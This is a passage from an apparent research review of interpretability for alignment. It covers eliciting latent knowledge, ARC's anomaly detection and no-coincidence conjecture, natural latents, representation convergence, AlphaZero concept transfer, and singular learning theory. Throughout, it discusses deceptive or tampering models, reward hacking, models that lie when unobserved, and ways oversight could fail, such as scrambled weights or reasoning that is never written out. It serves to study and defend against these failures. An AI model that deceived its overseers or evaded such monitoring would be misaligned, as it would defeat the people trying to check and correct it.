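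The same argument applies to probes, since a probe is a simple reporter. If researchers train one on people's judgements of which statements are true, it may learn to detect which statements people would believe, and its test score will be perfect whether it detects belief or truth. Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. Someone who labels a feature "diamond present" has only seen examples in which a diamond appeared to be present. Anyone who proposes such a method should be able to explain why it would find T rather than H.

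### Two repairs and how they fail

One repair is to get better answers from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then says what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets this training question wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

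The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter does as well in training as the direct translator. But the AI might later exploit an effect in the camera's transistors that depends on physics no human knows. The thorough person would miss it, so the reporter's answer would be that the diamond is safe.

The builder can extend the repair by having AI assistants teach people new science until they understand what the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues grant that the assistants are honest. They still find a counterexample, because training a network to predict something may take far less computation than explaining it. A network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. People would then always understand less than the predictor had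 learned, unless they used far more computation than its developers did.

A different repair leaves the answers alone and penalises complicated reporters. Training would minimise

L = L_answers + λ · size(reporter)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while the direct translator only needs to know where the predictor keeps a few facts. The penalty therefore seems to favour honesty.

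But the human simulator's size depends on the human and stays the same as the predictor grows, while the direct translator may have to grow too. The translator can easily count the people in a room if the predictor reasons about solid objects, but it needs more and more steps to identify people if the predictor reasons about molecules, atoms or fields. Once the translator is larger than the human simulator, the penalty selects the simulator.

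A repair of this kind could work on every model that researchers can test today and fail on a larger one, so an experiment could miss the problem. Researchers can see from the argument on paper that they need to measure how fast the size of an honest reporter grows with the size of the predictor.

The breaker has a weaker case against a penalty on computing time. The direct translator can reuse the computation the predictor has already done, which is most of what it needs, while the human simulator has to work out the human's beliefs from scratch. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a well-chosen set of hard questions could make the direct translator faster than the human simulator. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that the puzzle has a worst-case solution, and 25% that a year's work would substantially change the outlook.

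### Explanations that no one has to read

The Alignment Research Center then moved to a plan that relies less on human answers. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides this plan into three steps: define what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour, find explanations for the important behaviours, and check whether a particular output happened for the reason given.

A heuristic explanation estimates a model's behaviour from its structure, using plausible assumptions where a proof is out of reach. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which describes the centre's work in 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure suggests that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

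10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding this out by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. If the conditions are linked, the estimate could be much too low, but the centre hopes that a better explanation would then reveal the link.

The centre wants its estimates to be mechanistic. It has no formal definition of the term, but roughly means that the estimates are made without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a first analysis puts a model's average output at 0, and someone then tries 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because nothing found in the model's structure would make it output 1 on the other inputs too. Not assuming that untested inputs behave like tested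 ones makes this kind of estimate suited to the problem of deceptive alignment.

Since 2025 the centre has worked towards what it calls the matching sampling principle. Take any model M and a suitable explanation of it, no more than proportionally longer than the model itself. A mechanistic estimator should then be able to use the computing time of about 1/ε² runs of M and have a mean squared error of at most

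ε² · Var(M)

which is the error of random sampling with the same number of runs. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer, so the full version averages the error over many questions about M. If a method can match sampling on every model, the centre expects it to do far better than sampling on trained ones, which have a lot of structure to exploit.

An algorithm will use these explanations, so they can be as long as the network and just as hard for people to read. The centre doesn't think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the dangerous parts of a network. Most other interpretability research aims for explanations that people can follow, so it needs an answer to ontology mismatch, which this programme may not need.

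In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that estimates the average output of a simple kind of network without running it. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. The networks had random, untrained weights, so they contained no learned goals or concepts to explain. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extended related methods to other random problems, such as estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has.

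### Flagging outputs with unusual causes

The centre proposes to catch tampering through mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first explain why a model behaves as it does in ordinary cases, then flag any output that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose a model often predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. Ordinarily, this prediction results from another, that a person will stand in front of the camera. If it once results instead from a prediction that someone will hold up a photograph, the output looks normal but has a different cause. The owners would only need to notice that the usual explanation had failed, without working out how the model represents photographs.

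The plan depends on finding explanations, which the Alignment Research Center identified as the plan's main technical risk. One hopeful argument is that developers could search for the explanation while they train the model. If each small change to the model requires only an equally small change to the explanation, the search takes about as much compute as the training.

But explanations can be larger than what they explain. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, yet some regularities in it might depend on a particular arrangement of 250 cells. The centre replies that an arrangement common enough to matter would also turn up in a search that takes no more computation than running the model, but it has not proved that this always works.

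If the search is hopeless, perhaps no efficient procedure can tell a plan that protects the diamond from one that fakes the picture. In that case, even perfect training answers would not produce an honest reporter, and it would be doubtful whether the model "knew" about the tampering.

Progress on anomaly detection has been slow. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, says that anomaly detection would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well in a way the developers didn't intend) if it worked. But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the centre has mostly set it aside while it studies why models perform well.

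The same account describes a worst case that threatens almost any method for reading a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond its output for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled like that, no probe or circuit analysis could find a hidden goal in them. The centre therefore plans to watch the model during training and record each structure as it forms. The worst case is a reason to ask what a method assumes about how the weights were produced, especially if a capable model could influence its own training. It does not justify rejecting every method that reads finished models, because ordinary training may never produce such weights.

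### The no-coincidence conjecture

The programme is based on the assumption that explanations exist, which comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. He proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3s made up 11% of the digits of π instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even without a proof. A trained network is a similar coincidence, since it performs far better than almost any network with random weights.

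In February 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turned a version of this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits. Circuits here are networks of simple logical operations on bits, not the circuits researchers trace in language models. A reversible circuit is one whose operations are all reversible, so two different inputs never give the same output. For a reversible circuit C with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

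The conjecture says that there is an algorithm V, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π and meets two conditions:

1. For every C that has property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of C, for which V(C, π) = 1.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

"Polynomial" means the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. The advice serves as an explanation, which V checks. Every circuit with the surprising property must have an explanation that V accepts, and almost all random circuits must have none.

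A counting argument shows how surprising the property is. An input that ends in n zeros has 2n bits left to choose, so there are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle of all possible strings, each of these inputs has a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving an output that ends in n zeros. Treating the chances as independent, the probability that none of them does is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

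For n = 10 there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect about 1,024 of them to give an output ending in ten zeros. The chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

Some circuits have the property because of their simple structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an ending of n zeros into n ones. The true share of circuits with the property is much higher than the formula gives, because small circuits can't represent most random shuffles. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that short advice can describe.

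V may also accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the others with no visible pattern. The same kind of count now gives a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, that the property holds. Some circuits of this type have the property for no better reason than this, so V can't require a better one. It will therefore also accept others that lack the property. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. By allowing a few mistakes, the centre made a much weaker claim.

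Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture as of December 2026. A follow-up, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, shows that if a slightly weaker version of the conjecture and an additional assumption both hold, V could be made to reject any proportion short of 100% of the circuits that lack the property. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, though researchers might still find a V that seems to work.

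Refuting the conjecture would matter more, because the centre says it might then lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change direction. Even if the conjecture is true, it would show only that short advice exists, and finding that advice could still be too slow to be practical.

### Small networks that resist explanation

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) tests how far interpretability can get with real trained networks. It is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The models the centre has studied most receive a list of numbers one at a time and must output the position of the second-largest.

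Each model keeps a short list h of internal numbers, which starts at zero. When a new number x arrives, the model computes

h ← ReLU(Wh + ux)

where W and u are weights that it learned and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. At the end it computes a score Rh for each position and picks the highest.

For a list of two numbers, the researchers built a perfect version by hand. It has u = (1, −1), the rows of W are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of R are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the 3, h = ReLU(3, −3) = (3, 0). After the 5, h = ReLU(−3 + 5, 3 − 5) = (2, 0). The scores are (2, −2), so it picks the first position, which is correct.

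The trained model has the same pattern of signs, but two quantities that should cancel exactly differ by about one part in 2,048. From this difference, the researchers calculated that the model should make about one error in 13,000 lists, which is very close to the measured rate. They needed only a few calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explanation |
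|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

The centre calls an explanation full when the surprise in the facts it relies on is no more than training could account for. For the smallest model, the researchers put this surprise at about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparisons between quantities, and 22 for the two near-cancellations. Training plausibly had to supply about that much information to find such a model. Checking every case would not count as a full explanation of a deeper network, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

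The researchers partly understood the 432-parameter model. One of its 16 neurons stores roughly the largest number before the latest one. Another stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others help compute the largest number with one particular entry left out, which is useful because this value is lower than the overall maximum only when the missing entry was the largest. Using this idea, they built a 22-neuron model by hand that gets 99% of lists right.

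But they explained only five neurons this way, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that are harder to separate. They couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in their own model, and they didn't track how the errors in their approximations add up. As a result, they can't derive the 95.3% from the weights as accurately as they can estimate it by sampling with the same amount of compute. They pose this as an open challenge.

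Some readers have taken it up. One found that the network becomes perfectly accurate if every number except the two largest is replaced with zero, which made its internal patterns easier to see. Another fitted simple formulas to several neurons. These are advances, but describing patterns in a network's activity is easier than deducing its accuracy from its weights. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still presented the models as uninterpreted and the target as surprisingly difficult.

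Large language models can do all these tasks easily, so a method that claims to explain such a model completely should easily explain one with 432 parameters. The failure is weaker evidence against the centre's own programme, because people did most of this analysis by hand, as a warm-up, and the centre is looking for an algorithm to replace them. The failure is even weaker evidence against methods that look for only one property, since they may not need a complete explanation.

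### Soares and Christiano on the core difficulty

Even a perfect solution to the diamond puzzle might not help with the problem that worries Soares most, a system that becomes too capable for its reporter to understand at the sharp left turn. He thinks the plan also has a problem if the reporter does keep up. A reporter that can understand an alien mind must itself be very capable, so developers would have to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. He thinks the plan works only if most abilities come from slow, steady training.

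Christiano replied in the comments that the centre does consider systems that improve outside training. Its researchers imagine, for example, a system whose model of cause and effect holds in any setting, one that reasons through long chains of deduction, and one that keeps learning by trial and error after deployment. They then ask whether their methods would still work. He found real problems but no fatal ones.

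He also thought that Soares had misunderstood the reporter. Developers would update it along with the model, rather than use a separate AI to decode a model that has already been trained. The problem is therefore how to get from a good reporter before one small training step to a good reporter after it. He asked Soares to describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter failed, and considered the argument too vague to work on without that description. He saw no pattern of failures that needed the sharp left turn as an explanation, because existing proposals already fail for simpler reasons.

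John Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely may be the hard part, in which case Christiano's approach fails automatically. Researchers often notice similar obstacles in many plans before they can say exactly what the obstacles have in common, and he thought ignoring that evidence was a mistake. He added that the approach would tend to produce plans that overlook unknown dangers.

Christiano answered that he was asking for examples, not a formal theory. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard. The fix doesn't make the internet secure, but he thinks people learn about the general problem by working on specific attacks.

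Another member of the team said that the work is meant to help define a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue, and was never intended to solve the sharp left turn. The team also didn't expect to find deception just by asking, because a model might not know that it is deceptive. The 2021 report was somewhat more hopeful, arguing that similar techniques would probably help with deceptive alignment, since both problems require training that selects an honest system over another that scores equally well.

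Soares has not described a case that breaks the plan, and Christiano has not shown that there is none. Christiano's demand for examples is reasonable when someone wants to reject a method, because its inventors can then repair it or explain why the case won't arise. Asking for examples is less helpful when deciding whether to trust a method. If capabilities jump, the important counterexample may be one that nobody could have described beforehand, and a method's record against all the others would be little evidence of how it will do.

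## Asking whether a method would carry over to more capable models

Researchers develop interpretability methods on today's models, but the core problems concern later ones. If later models are only larger, running the same method with more computing power may be enough. Changes other than size could stop a method from working.

A more capable model may use concepts that no human has. Nobody could label the examples needed to train a probe for such a concept. A sparse autoencoder can find a feature without labels, but a person still has to work out what the feature means.

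Developers may also change the architecture, or build models that no longer write out their reasoning. Today's models often reason in text before they answer, and people have caught misaligned models by reading that text. A future model could instead pass lists of numbers from one step of its reasoning to the next. A text monitor could then no longer check the reasoning, though a probe might still work if someone refitted it.

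Finally, a model may gain abilities outside training, as Soares expects. A model that keeps good notes could become much more capable while its weights stay the same, and a tool that tracks changes in the weights would not detect the improvement.

In Soares's brain-imaging story, the scans work while mammals are picturing things and fail once a species starts to think abstractly. Early on, the researchers can see that the animals eat because they are hungry, and would prefer them to eat for the sake of their genetic fitness. No early mammal can represent genetic fitness, so the researchers put off the correction until the animals are clever enough to understand it. By then, the animals think in abstractions that the scans can't decode. Anyone who plans to wait until a model has the right concept before making it the model's goal needs tools that can still interpret the model at that point.

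### Concepts that people and machines don't share

In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023) pictures ontology mismatch as two overlapping circles, H for the concepts humans have and M for those a machine has. Her example of a concept that doesn't translate is the Korean word *jeong*, an affection somewhere between liking and love that is never romantic and only grows with time. A foreigner has to learn a good deal about Korean culture to understand it, and people and machines start with even less in common than people from two cultures do.

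If people value something that the model has no concept of, developers can't find that concept inside the model and direct the model toward it. An auditor may also see a feature become active and not know what it represents, because the model has a concept that people lack.

Kim argues that her field went wrong for years by assuming that models represent the world the way people do. Researchers built saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and they worked with pixels because people can see them. In 2018, Kim and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, which made its answers meaningless, and the maps looked almost the same as before. They later proved that for a whole family of these methods, a score of zero doesn't mean that the network ignores the pixel. They also tested whether a user could predict from the scores if changing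 an input would change the answer, and many of the methods did about as well as guessing.

These methods failed on ordinary networks, so a method can have this problem long before models become superhuman. Randomising a network's weights is also an easy check on any new method, because an explanation that stays the same afterwards can't depend on what the network learned.

### Natural latents

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, humans and more capable models will share many of the concepts that matter. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out conditions that guarantee one mind's concept can be expressed in terms of another's.

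A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. Call the two batches X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, neither batch gives any further information about the other: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
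- **Redundancy.** Either batch alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most some small ε, where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a good example. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature would learn almost nothing more about one chunk from the positions of the molecules in a distant one.

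The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, a person who knows this learns nothing more about the second batch from the first. The bias is also roughly redundant, because both batches give similar estimates of it.

Wentworth and Lorell measure redundancy using a cruder quantity, the median of a batch, which is determined by whether most of the flips were heads. They assume that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Someone who has seen only the second batch still has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure, about 0.06 bits. A thousand flips fix the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, with an uncertainty of about one bit.

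The median is redundant but not natural, because it fails mediation. Coins with biases of 0.6 and 0.9 both give mostly heads, so they usually have the same median. Someone who knows only the median can therefore still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.

The main theorem is that a variable that mediates between the batches determines any variable that is redundant across them. The reason is that whatever both batches reveal must pass through the thing that connects them. If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty is at most

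ε_mediation + 2 · ε_redundancy

For the coin, this is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so anyone who knows the bias can nearly always give the median.

Now suppose that Alice is a person and Bob is an AI. They make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. If Alice's variable is natural and Bob's mediates, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. Only a natural variable has this guarantee. Bob could use the raw flips of either batch as his latent variable, since each batch trivially mediates. Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases only if each batch alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

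For an interpretability method, the attraction is that the guarantee doesn't depend on how Bob is built. It would hold for a new architecture, and for a model that learned outside training, as long as the assumptions did. They are demanding:

- Alice and Bob agree in their predictions about both parts of the data. They may disagree about other things, but a more capable AI is useful largely because it predicts better than people do, and the guarantee doesn't reach those predictions.
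- They agree on how to divide the data into parts.
- Bob's latent variables account for everything that connects the parts.
- A natural latent exists for those parts. An exact one exists only when both parts fix the value of some quantity and are otherwise independent, which is rare. Most interesting cases are approximate.

Even when all this holds, researchers still have to find the variable. If Bob stores only the raw flips, someone has to count them to get the median. In a large network, the equivalent of counting might take an impractical amount of computation, which would bring back the problem of reporters that grow along with the model they report on. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive reason for hope, though they haven't proved it. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can pass only a little information from one part of its processing to another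 should tend to use it.

### Concepts that depend on the observer

Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to share some human concepts, particularly those that help predict the natural world, such as electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts about what one can do with things, and the least on concepts that depend on the mind using them. For example, whether a proof is "easy to understand" depends on the reader. An AI with no experience of effort might sort problems by the kind of method that solves them, and have no category that matches our "easy to understand".

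He thinks that human values and corrigibility both depend heavily on the observer in this way. If so, a method could easily find "electron" and "diamond" in a model but fail to find the concepts that matter most for alignment.

Wentworth agrees that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. But an AI that predicts people may well need the concept "easy for a human to understand", and researchers could find that concept in the AI without assuming that the AI cares about it. Others have made the same argument about values. People's behaviour depends partly on their values, so an accurate model of their behaviour may contain those values as a fairly explicit variable. Wentworth also suspects that corrigibility has a simple core that depends less on the observer than it seems. He would use a powerful AI for science and engineering first, which requires few concepts that depend on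 the observer.

This reply is fairly strong for concepts that an AI needs to predict people. It is weaker for corrigibility, because human history has few examples of powerful agents willingly letting weaker ones correct them, so predicting people gives an AI little reason to form the concept.

The mathematics doesn't settle the question for values either. To apply the theorem, someone would have to pick two sets of observations, perhaps a person's choices at work and at home, and show that each set alone is enough to recover the same values. But for many people, those two sets would suggest rather different values.

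Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably point an AI at the concept, even if a good translation of it exists. He thinks this doubt accounts for more of the disagreement.

### Evidence on whether networks converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, whether they learn from text or images. The original experiment used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image and its caption, the researchers found the ten images most similar to the image according to a vision model and the ten captions most similar to the caption according to a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both sets. The overlap was larger for stronger language models.

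Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some measures of similarity rise with size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wide networks look alike by chance when there are few samples. Deep ones offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and noted a score τ that shuffled data rarely exceeds. They then replaced each raw score s with

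(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or with zero if s was below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes about 0.17.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the overall layout.

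Even the shared neighbours may be a product of the small collection. If it contains only two cars, each will be the other's neighbour in both models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items. A car's nearest neighbour in the vision model could then be a car in the same pose, while its nearest neighbour in the language model was a caption about the same make of car. Agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between images and text held steady when the nearest 1% were counted as neighbours instead of the nearest ten, so the models do share broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement only up to a point. Recent language models also don't follow the original trend when their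 ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between models than Gröger and colleagues had. For each model, it linked all the samples into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then compared which samples were directly linked. These links also matched more closely between more capable models, so convergence isn't limited to close neighbours. But the trend flattened as the comparison required distances to match more closely.

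A probe is a direction in one particular model's activations, so these results suggest that it probably won't work unchanged in the next model. The relationships it relies on may well still be there, in which case refitting the probe would work. Comparing images with text is also a harder test than most methods face, since a method usually has to move between language models, which agree with each other much more. But language models learn from much the same human text, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the world would lead any capable mind to these concepts.

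A trend that holds as models improve can later reverse, as happened in vision research. For years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cited this kind of match with brains as supporting evidence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that the trend reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. At that point the best networks explained roughly half the variation in the neurons' responses. A network from 2023 that beat humans on a version of the test matched the neurons about as well as one from 2019.

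Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of a picture they found useful for recognising the object. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other things, such as background textures and even labels in the image. Some of these are probably shortcuts that happen to work on the test, not deeper concepts. Training a network to use the same parts of the picture as people made it predict the neurons better again, so the trend is not inevitable. But someone who relied on networks seeing as humans do would have had years of encouraging results before the trend reversed.

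### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Most networks learn from human data, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network, although it wasn't trained on any human games (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). This is some of the best evidence for natural abstractions, though chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules that are the same for humans and AlphaZero.

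Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that humans lacked. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference and that it corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They looked for the v with the smallest total size ‖v‖₁ for which

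v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those along a rejected one. The concept is therefore more strongly present in the line AlphaZero chose. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Most of the directions they found were useless or familiar, so they filtered them. To favour knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training, they used positions on which two late versions disagreed. They then trained an earlier version, which rarely chose the same move as the final one in positions of that type, on examples of each concept. They kept a concept if this training helped the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did, which removed 97.6% of the concepts. Finally, they kept a direction only if they could rebuild it more accurately from activations on AlphaZero's games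 than from activations on human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

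| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance leaves Black's king weaker. In one continuation, White can then give up a queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice loses without the pawn move. Afterwards the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever.

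The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also describes a concept that a grandmaster seems not to have learned: AlphaZero values space and active pieces above material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before being taught the concept, but missed it in another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that humans rank familiar considerations differently than AlphaZero does, for instance by hurrying to make the king safe.

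The experiment shows that people can sometimes extract a concept from a superhuman system and learn to use it. It is only a proof of concept, because it had just four players. All four received the lessons, so there was no comparison group, and they may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The filter also kept only concepts that another network could learn quickly from examples, so the results are little evidence about the concepts it rejected.

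A further difficulty for alignment is that the grandmasters learned to find moves without anyone being able to say exactly what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the bishop puzzle only loosely, and admit that it isn't obvious what its examples have in common. But an auditor who has to decide whether a concept is dangerous needs to know what it means, and usually has no equivalent of a stronger player's move to check the answer against.

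### Studying how training builds a model

Researchers in developmental interpretability study the training process instead of the finished model. They ask, for example, what stages a network goes through before a particular mechanism forms. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the main aim is to understand these processes, not to forecast later behaviour. But if researchers knew why training produces one mechanism and not another, they might be able to predict how a model will generalise even if they don't understand all its concepts.

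Much of this work uses singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Take all the settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ

and λ is called the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the range 100 times in the first network but only ten times in the second. For a model with d weights that the data fix completely, λ is d/2, and every direction in which the weights can move freely lowers it. It therefore works as a count of the parameters a solution really uses.

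Watanabe's theory links λ to which solutions a learner prefers. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the preferred solution is roughly the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is its average loss. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has L = 0.05 and λ = 100. With 1,000 examples the totals are about 169 and 741, so the learner prefers the simple solution. With 100,000 they are about 10,115 and 6,151, and it prefers the complicated one. A learner can therefore switch from one way of solving a task to another as data accumulate, which might help to explain why some abilities appear abruptly.

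This bears on deception, the hardest problem in alignment. If an honest model and a deceptive one get the same training loss, their nL terms are equal, and which one is preferred depends on λ. Someone who could estimate λ for both would have a reason to expect one over the other before training finished. This is a hope for the theory, and nobody appears to have compared the two estimates.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) points out that most of the theory's results are about Bayesian learners, whereas developers train networks by taking small steps that reduce the loss, which needn't lead to the most probable weights. Researchers have still found the theory useful in practice. For example, the coefficient marks stages of learning in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter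 Scale* (2026) sets out the larger goal of using such measurements during training to detect when and where a mechanism forms, and identifies three obstacles. Since λ describes the weights, it would also miss anything a model learned later from its own notes.

### Questions to put to a proposal

A judge can find out a good deal about whether a method will last by asking its inventors the following:

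1. Which concepts must the model share with people, and do they describe the world or depend on the observer? Success with "French" or "electron" is weak evidence about "what the user would object to".
2. At what point does a person have to recognise something? If people must label every feature, the inventors should say what happens to features that nobody can label, and whether their share grows with the size of the model.
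3. Has anyone run the method on a later model, or one with a different architecture, without redesigning it? Refitting a probe automatically is a small cost. Weeks of expert work on each new model may be too slow when capabilities are rising quickly.
4. What would the method detect if a model became more capable after training, with the same weights?
5. How would its users notice that it had stopped working? A method that returns "unknown" when it meets an unfamiliar concept is much safer than one that always returns the nearest human concept.

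A method may be tied to one generation of models if it reads only written reasoning or needs a component that other systems lack. For example, Schut and colleagues got their contrasting lines of play from AlphaZero's explicit search, so applying the same procedure to a language model would require another source of better and worse plans. It is also a bad sign if the inventors chose the layer, the threshold and the examples by hand for the one model they report on. Results on several sizes of one model family are better evidence, but a trend can reverse, as it did in the vision networks, so it helps to ask separately for results on the newest and most capable model.

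If capabilities rise smoothly, a method that works on one generation of models and takes a month to adapt to the next could still be very useful, because researchers can check the adapted version on concepts they already understand. If Soares is right that capabilities will jump suddenly in a "sharp left turn", researchers may not have time to adapt the method.

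## Working out how much of a model must be explained

A method that still works on the newest model will explain only part of it. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. If an auditor finds a mechanism that makes the model lie when nobody is checking, that is important even if 99% of the model is unexplained. But to conclude that the model has no such mechanism, the auditor has to consider whether one could be in the parts the method left out.

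### Finding one mechanism and ruling out all of them

Researchers don't need to understand a whole model to check whether they have found a mechanism that makes it lie. They can remove the mechanism and see whether the model stops lying, then activate it in a harmless conversation and see whether the model starts. A feature that only recognises lies, without causing them, would usually fail these tests.

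No single intervention can confirm that a mechanism is absent, so the auditor has to reason from how much the search covered. Say there is a 10% chance beforehand that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and that the tools explain 90% of the model and miss nothing in that part. If the mechanism could equally well be anywhere, the chance that it exists after a clean result is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

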